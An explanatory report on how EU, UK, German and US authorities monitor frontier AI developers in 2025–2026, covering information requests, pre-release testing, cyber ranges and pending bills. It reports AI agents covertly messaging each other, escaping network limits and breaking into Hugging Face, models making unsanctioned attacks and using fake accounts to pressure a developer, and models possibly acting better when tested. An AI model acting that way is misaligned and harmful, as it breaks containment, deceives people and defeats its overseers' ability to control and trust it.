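The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, found the "Simple request for information" more complex than its title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

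Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview two days later (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked the companies how they keep people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, particularly those that had not published a summary of their training data.

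Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), dated September 1, describes requests for information sent to dozens of companies. It quotes a written statement from Virkkunen that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. The number of companies suggests that these were the August requests, not a new set.

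Euractiv also reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which it can impose a fine. Article 91 does not distinguish between first and second requests, and a company that ignores the first already appears to be in breach. The Commission may have chosen to warn companies before fining them.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the question of reach

By October 9, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their AI systems, according to dpa-AFX's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The attacks were the Hugging Face hack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that both companies had already voluntarily disclosed documents that the AI Office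 judged insufficient.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Hugging Face hack happened during a test, so on a strict reading, the duties on systemic risk did not apply to the model if OpenAI had not yet released it.

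There are good arguments on the other side. Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if the duty began only at release. The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, covers serious incidents, including cyberattacks, over a model's whole life. If the model that caused an incident was already on sale in some version, or went on sale later, the AI Office could treat the incident as evidence about the company's security and risk assessment for that model.

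Euractiv reported over the summer that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, so the company does not seem to have relied on the strict reading at first. California concluded that the same hack did not meet its reporting threshold.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a Commission spokesperson, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the incidents and is closer to the early warning a supervisor would want.

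The same newsletter reports an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. The Commission could already start on this under Article 92, at least for individual models.

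On December 6, the Commission was "currently assessing" replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations of both companies could open as early as that month. A formal investigation would start the procedure that can end in a fine, but the AI Office can ask for more documents or test a model without opening one.

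The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines would take longer. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, then cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. According to Christoph, none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

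## What access do the UK and national governments in the EU have?

The British government regularly tests American frontier models before their release, but it has no legal right to see them and relies on the companies' consent. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, but it dropped the request within weeks. National governments in the EU have little formal power over frontier models because the European Commission supervises the providers, though some governments, including Germany's, have set up their own testing bodies.

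### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and that only governments could test for national security dangers because such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and tied it more closely to defence and policing. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) among the institute's partners. It also announced a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute continued its earlier research, including on whether a model does what its developers intend and whether people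 could control one that doesn't.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation, not a regulator. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to public supercomputers. Bloomberg has described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

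Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. They also credit it with attracting skilled technical people to government even though it pays less than companies do.

### Zero Energy, step by step

Much of UK AISI's best-known work concerns hacking. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates the 32-step attack on a company network that Kimi K3 later attempted. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

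Because that network had no defenders, the testers then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The testers followed many of the security practices that experts recommend to real companies and, unlike in the earlier ranges, did not plant a weak path for the model to find.

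UK AISI ran three OpenAI models on it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The testers had not seen this in their ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

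The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking, and the results cover only one network and one company's models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test other laboratories' models. Still, the change from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every finished run is too large to attribute to chance.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, rating it "Critical" for hacking under its own rules, and UK AISI said its results supported that rating. There is no public sign that OpenAI changed the model, its safeguards or its launch date because of the test, though it may have done so privately. The public did not see UK AISI's results until December 1, after the launch.

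In an earlier test, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI checked whether the model would attack unauthorised targets during a hacking exercise. Other language models simulated the scenario. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). OpenAI still released the model, which shows that an unwelcome finding from UK AISI does not necessarily stop a launch. The release was not necessarily reckless, because the testers had turned off the filters designed to block this behaviour.

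By then, there was an obvious reason to use simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in another UK AISI evaluation, the model had used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models could tell they were being tested.

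### Access that Washington can interrupt

For most of 2026, British testers had early access to the leading American models, including Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic did not agree to share Mythos with the European Commission until June. Read literally, the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered British and European officials like any other foreigners, until the department lifted it at the end of the month.

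In July, CNBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic now needed White House approval for their lists of early-access partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* notes that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A European government or bank that wanted early access to either company's models would presumably have needed White House approval too.

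UK AISI lost some of its access in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The reason emerged about two weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report.

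A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. This is partly reasonable, because if a model can find flaws in American networks, each additional organisation with access adds a risk that the model or its findings will leak. But the UK is one of the closest US intelligence allies, and UK AISI's staff look for the same dangers as CAISI's. Excluding them also meant that fewer skilled people examined the model before its release.

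The administration had reversed itself by October 11, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. In practice it lasted longer, because UK AISI already lacked access to Mythos 5.1 on September 9, more than a month before the reversal. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that OpenAI, at least, has since resumed sharing models before release.

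On October 13, two days after the reversal became public, Conner still considered it an open question whether the secret US review framework itself restricts sharing with foreign governments. If the framework had banned such sharing, the White House would probably not have needed to make a separate request. But the official who spoke to Politico said that US review first had been "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests a standing rule, written or not. Anthropic appears to have complied with the request without a legal order.

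### The law Britain promised

Labour won the British general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government began drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, as the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes. More than two years later, it had not passed such a bill.

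Ministers instead defended the existing approach, in which ordinary regulators police AI where people use it, for example in medicine or finance, and nobody regulates how companies develop the models. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give UK AISI statutory powers, Clark (2025) answered for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. According to Westminster Brief, another minister gave much the same reply in May 2026 to an MP who called voluntary commitments insufficient. The minister added that a new policing act let the government extend rules on illegal content to chatbots, though such rules have little to do with whether a model can hack into a power company.

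The government's tone changed over the summer, after AI agents went outside their limits during hacking tests. In August Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, still defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In September the government refused to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In early October ministers still could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

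Later that month the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever the companies are based. If Parliament passes it in that form, the UK, which has no compulsory powers over frontier laboratories, would gain some that resemble the AI Office's. These powers would come from an amendment to a cybersecurity bill rather than the dedicated law that Labour had promised. On November 17 Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described UK AISI as having no power to compel access.

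The events of September are the best argument for the clause, because they showed that the institute's main activity depended on a decision made in Washington. But a British statute would not remove that dependence. If the White House told a company in San Francisco to withhold a model and British law required the company to hand it over, the company would probably obey its own government and might delay its British launch. The UK would have more leverage over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

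A compulsory power could also harm UK AISI's existing relationship with companies, which may talk more freely to researchers than to inspectors who could use the answers against them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. A compromise would be to keep the voluntary tests and use the compulsory power only when a company refuses them.

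### What national authorities in the EU may do

National authorities in the EU can't enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work. Member states also have representatives on the board that the AI Office consults before it evaluates a model.

National governments in the EU have more say over products. If a German company built software for screening job applicants on top of an American model, a German authority would supervise the software. If the authority could not finish an investigation because it lacked information about the model, it could ask the AI Office for help. This will matter more from December 2027, when the rules for such software start to apply.

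Other laws apply to AI laboratories too. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. This power concerns privacy, so an authority could not use it to find out whether a model helps people make weapons.

### Germany's new institute

The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, which is probably the main reason some of them want their own testers. The AI Office checks whether companies obey the Act, but a finance or interior minister has more immediate questions, such as whether a new model could break into the country's banks. Germans debated this question in 2026 after the arrival of Claude Mythos, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026).

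Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026, to create an AI security institute (DE-AISI). Its tasks are to assess the risks of AI, review whether German law is adequate for a crisis and exchange information with other countries, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It is also meant to analyse advanced models and work towards common international standards. None of these research and advisory tasks obliges a laboratory to provide a model.

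The institute started work in Berlin on August 31, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported. Three days later, Wählisch wrote that Berlin, Munich, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were still competing to host it. The government had also not settled the institute's exact mandate, how it would work with existing agencies, or what would happen when its researchers found a serious risk. The last question may matter most, because a German tester who discovered a dangerous ability could not order the company to act and would have to persuade it or alert the AI Office.

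Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the institute should be a GmbH, a limited company, partly because it would struggle to hire people whom laboratories also want if it had to offer ordinary civil service salaries.

### Sharing tests and sharing models

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like UK AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Several of them use Inspect, the free software that UK AISI wrote for running evaluations, and so do testers in the United States. A shared tool makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test and check the result.

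The UK and Canada went a little further on October 13, 2026, two days after news of the American reversal. They agreed to share information on the risks and abilities of frontier models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

Such agreements let a small institute benefit from a larger one's experience, but they don't give it a model to test. UK AISI can't simply pass an unreleased American model to colleagues in Ottawa or Berlin, because the model belongs to the company. Institutes can test open-weight models together much more easily. UK AISI and CAISI needed nobody's permission to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

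## What new monitoring did lawmakers propose in 2025?

In 2025 two US senators proposed that the federal government test every frontier model and fine companies that refused. Their bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had not passed by early December 2026. Another bill would have protected employees who report dangers inside AI companies, and legislators in several states tried to make laboratories hire outside auditors. Other members of Congress wanted fewer rules for AI companies.

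In Europe the main rules were already law, so the argument there was about the Code of Practice and, from November, the Digital Omnibus.

These were the main American proposals:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Monitoring it would have created | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | documents and compulsory testing, with a ban on release for companies that don't take part | not passed |
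| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley (R), Coons (D) and others | reports from employees | not passed |
| TRAIN Act | Welch (D), Dean (D) | documents on training data, for copyright owners only | not passed |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | LaHood (R) | none, only security advice from the NSA | not passed as a separate bill |
| Annual audits in California and New York | drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | checks by private auditors | removed from both laws |
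| Annual audits in Illinois (HB 3506) and Michigan (HB 4668) | Didech (D), Lightner (R) | checks by private auditors | neither bill passed, but Illinois adopted audits in another law |
| RISE Act | Lummis (R) | published documents, in return for protection from lawsuits | not passed |
| SANDBOX Act | Cruz (R) | none; companies could ask to be excused from federal rules | not passed |
| American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act | Baumgartner (R) | none; would have suspended some state laws | not passed |

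All the federal bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### A testing programme in the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced their bill on September 29, 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53. Senator Hawley's office warned in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that AI's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". The federal government had stopped collecting mandatory reports from laboratories eight months earlier, when President Trump revoked Biden's order. FedScoop described the bill as a pitch for testing while Trump was turning away from Biden's emphasis on safety.

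The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. These laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and long experience of secret work. The bill does not mention CAISI, so the government could have ended up with two separate testing centres.

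The department's testers would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition covers:

- loss of control of an AI system
- the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns it into a weapon
- threats to critical infrastructure, such as power grids
- "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system, for example by hiding what it can do
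- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"

Testers can look for most of these in a laboratory, but no test of a model alone could measure its effect on jobs, because that depends mainly on what employers do with it.

The bill defines loss of control very broadly, as any case in which a system goes against its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The Hugging Face hack would easily have qualified, although California found that it did not meet the state's threshold. A chatbot that replied in English after a user asked for French would arguably qualify too. The breadth matters less because the bill does not require companies to report incidents, so the definition only determines what the testers look for.

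The department would use red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) about as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. It would also arrange outside assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. Each company would receive a formal report on the risks found in its model. The testing would be classified, and the bill does not require the department to publish any results, so the public might learn even less than it does from CAISI.

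### What developers would hand over

The duties would apply to anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would begin when a developer takes steps to start the training run, which could give officials months of warning before a release.

On request, a developer would have to give the department whatever it needed for the programme. This could include:

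- the system's code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights
- the software that runs the model and connects it to users
- detailed information about its training and design

Under the bill, companies would have to provide information only when the department asked for it, so the amount of monitoring would depend on how active the department was. The announcement from Hawley's office gave the impression that companies would have to submit information before every release.

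The EU's AI Office can also demand access to weights for an evaluation. The Senate bill goes further in one respect, since it refers to providing the materials to the Secretary, which suggests that officials would receive copies. The Energy Department could then hold the weights of most leading American models in one place, an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. The bill contains no rules for storing them. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but that would do little to prevent theft.

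The compute threshold is also outdated, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below it. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a law.

### The ban on release and the daily fine

A developer that did not take part, or refused a request for materials, could not deploy its model. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A laboratory that released a model while refusing to hand over the weights would owe at least $365 million after a year. The bill does not specify who would impose the fine or how a company could contest it. By comparison, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

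The bill would have made testing compulsory without creating a licensing system. A company that cooperated could release its model before the tests finished, or even if they went badly, because the bill sets no safety standard and gives the department no power to refuse or delay a release.

"Deploy" means providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing its weights. A laboratory that defied the department could therefore keep using a model internally, but it would still face the daily fine, because the duty to take part applies whether or not the laboratory releases anything.

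Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about security regulation, called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was "certain to morph" into active regulation. The first point is fair, since requiring a company to hand over its most valuable secrets or pay $1 million a day would have much the same effect as regulating it. "Certain" is too strong, because Congress would have to pass another law to create permanent rules, and the programme would end after seven years unless renewed.

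The blog also pointed out that the bill provides no new funding, which is a serious practical weakness. UK AISI has £66 million a year and tests models only by agreement, while the Energy Department would have had to pay for compulsory tests, and the staff to run them, from its existing budget.

### The plan for Congress

The sponsors presented the programme as a way to collect evidence before deciding on permanent rules. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight and then update it at least once a year. In the plan, the Secretary would summarise the test results, recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and state whether a new agency was needed.

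Beyond testing, the plan would have to outline automated, continuous monitoring of AI chips and cloud computing, which might reveal a large training run even if the developer did not report it. The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

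The timetable was slow for this industry. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the first plan would have been due on September 24, 2026, after the Hugging Face hack.

### The push for a vote in September 2026

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, the sponsor of the SANDBOX Act. Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2938*, showed no further action in June 2026.

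In September Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. They argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) and cited recent cases in which groups of AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. A week earlier, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about the dangers of their products.

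The bill was the same a year later, as Solender's article links to the text the senators introduced in September 2025, with the 10^26 threshold unchanged. On September 29, 2026, Hawley announced a separate bill on who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. At a hearing the next day, Blumenthal was still urging senators to support the Energy Department programme, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

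The request came at a bad time because House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November elections. The sponsors would also have needed many more Republicans, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican who had proposed an AI "kill switch" controlled by companies, told Everett and Gold (2026) that passing an AI bill before the elections "would be impossible" and would probably remain so in the weeks between the elections and the new Congress (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By early December, there was no public sign that the Commerce Committee had taken up the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

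### Protecting people inside the laboratories

When no inspector is present, an employee may be the only person who can tell the government that a laboratory skipped a test or left a bad result out of its report. Such tips also help officials with the power to demand documents, because they then know which file to request. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, refers to employees' "firsthand knowledge of practices that may jeopardize public safety" (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

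Restrictive non-disclosure agreements can discourage employees from speaking even if a court would refuse to enforce them, because few employees want to risk a lawsuit. In 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about allegations that the company used illegally restrictive agreements of this kind, according to his office.

On May 15, 2025, Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing them for reporting two kinds of problem.

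The first is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. The second, an "AI violation", includes AI-related breaches of federal law and any failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The reference to danger is important because federal law contains few rules for frontier developers.

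Luskin emphasises in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, only to act in good faith. The bill's test is slightly stricter. It requires a reasonable belief that the problem is real, so an honest but baseless suspicion might not be enough.

Suppose an engineer outside the safety team finds that a laboratory keeps the weights of its best model on a poorly protected server, though nobody has stolen them yet. The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 would probably not cover this engineer. Under the federal bill, the engineer could report this to a supervisor, a regulator, the police, the Attorney General or any member of Congress.

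If the company then fired the engineer, the engineer could file a complaint with the Labor Department. If there was no final decision after 180 days, the engineer could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An engineer who won would be reinstated and receive double back pay with interest, plus compensation that covers legal costs. No contract could take these rights away, including one that requires private arbitration first.

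The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or on social media. It would have protected the employees who spoke out publicly in September 2026 if they had told Congress the same things instead. The bill also gives officials no new power to act on what they hear. A senator who learned about the unprotected server could question the company or ask a committee to issue a subpoena, but could not order the company to move the weights.

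Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Cassidy chairs the committee responsible for the bill. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on it himself. As of August 3, 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the Senate bill and its House version only as introduced, and no vote appears to have followed.

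### Smaller bills in Congress

No other federal bill of 2025 appears to have required testing, though several would have made more information available or improved security. Steptoe's list shows that none of those described here had moved past introduction by August 2026.

The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners, such as authors and musicians, use an administrative subpoena to find out which of their works a developer had used in training. It would not help officials worried about weapons. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would let people sue developers for harm caused by their systems. Lawsuits can force a company to produce internal documents, though usually only after the harm has happened.

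Representative Darin LaHood's Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write a playbook for defending AI technology against theft. Laboratories would not have to follow the playbook or show whether they had. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to issue standards for security mechanisms in chips. Because the bill aims to keep advanced chips from unauthorized users, the government would learn more from it about hardware than about the models companies train on that hardware.

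### State proposals for compulsory audits

State lawmakers came closer to requiring outside checks. They usually proposed that a large developer write a safety protocol and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer had followed it. An auditor could look at internal records that the public never sees, which would make it harder for a company to publish good rules and ignore them. But the company would choose the standards it was audited against.

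Illinois's HB 3506, from the Democrat Daniel Didech, and Michigan's HB 4668, from the Republican Sarah Lightner, took this approach in 2025. Neither became law. California dropped similar requirements from SB 53, and New York dropped them from the RAISE Act.

Illinois has since adopted compulsory audits in SB 315. A Republican in Michigan supported the idea, which suggests that it did not divide state legislators strictly by party.

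### The SANDBOX Act and other proposals for fewer rules

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act on September 10, 2025, less than three weeks before the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product without obeying every rule that would normally apply. Cruz said companies needed "room to breathe", according to FedScoop. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites precedents, including a sandbox for all industries that Utah set up in 2021 and financial sandboxes in more than fifty countries.

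Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and identify the federal rules it wanted waived. It would have to describe the foreseeable risks, explain how it would reduce them and argue that the benefits outweighed them. The office would pass the application to the responsible agency within 14 days, and the agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the office could presume that the agency had no objection.

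The director of the White House office could also propose waivers without a company's request, and could grant a waiver on appeal after an agency had refused it. A waiver would last two years at first. Legisletter's *S. 2750* puts the total at up to ten years with renewals.

Cruz told lawmakers and companies that a sandbox "is not a free pass", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He argued that existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and copyright, would still apply to AI. The bill also requires an annual report to Congress on the waivers. The case for a sandbox is strongest where an old rule blocks a useful product for reasons unrelated to AI.

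The bill would have changed little for frontier laboratories in 2025, because hardly any federal safety rules applied to them, though it could have mattered more later. Its waivers would have applied to rules that agencies write, not to statutes, so a laboratory could not have used one to avoid the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's basic duty to hand over materials. But if the Energy Department had written detailed rules on how to hand them over, a laboratory could have asked the White House to suspend those rules.

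The SANDBOX Act was still in Cruz's own committee in May 2026, according to Legisletter, and there is no public sign that it has advanced since.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act proposed giving developers immunity from some civil lawsuits if they met certain conditions, including publishing documentation about their models. This would have given companies a reason to disclose more, but people harmed by a model could have lost lawsuits as a way to obtain documents the company had not published.

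Michael Baumgartner's American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act would have set a national AI policy and temporarily blocked certain state AI laws. He introduced it in the House after the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium on state laws. If it had passed without a companion bill on testing or reporting, it could have blocked state rules such as California's before the federal government had its own.

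## Why did calls for compulsory monitoring grow in 2026, and who opposes it?

In 2026 AI models became good enough at hacking to alarm the White House, and agents from at least three laboratories got into other organisations' systems without permission. Governments learned most of what they know about these incidents from the companies or journalists. This persuaded many people, including some who run the laboratories, that outside checks should be compulsory. President Trump has dismissed the idea, and other critics fear that officials would use approval powers slowly, secretly or for political ends.

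### Mythos and the Hugging Face hack

On April 7, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the news prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. UK AISI also tested Mythos that month, but the public warning came from Anthropic.

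The incident that supporters of compulsory monitoring cite most began in May, when OpenAI was training research models that it never planned to release. Agents that should have worked alone, without internet access, found ways to leave one another messages and get online. In July, during a hacking test, they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this timeline:

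| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message for other agents during training |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI responds to a security incident, but the leaders in charge don't realise that agents are communicating |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
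| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The announcement came about eight weeks after the first sighting inside OpenAI, and there is no public sign that any government knew sooner. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

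OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

The company also let in outside investigators. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). About 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

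Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted the outside investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although its staff had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators reported publicly on the agents' behaviour but agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

Officials mostly reacted by asking questions. The White House was monitoring the incident by July 23 (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). On August 4, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Senator Hawley opened an inquiry on September 10 and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Members of Congress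 had also demanded key records from OpenAI, but Mission Local found that they had little success.

### Other incidents and warnings from employees

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody forced either company to do so, which is some evidence that voluntary reporting works. But Reuters later tied OpenAI to another incident that it had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

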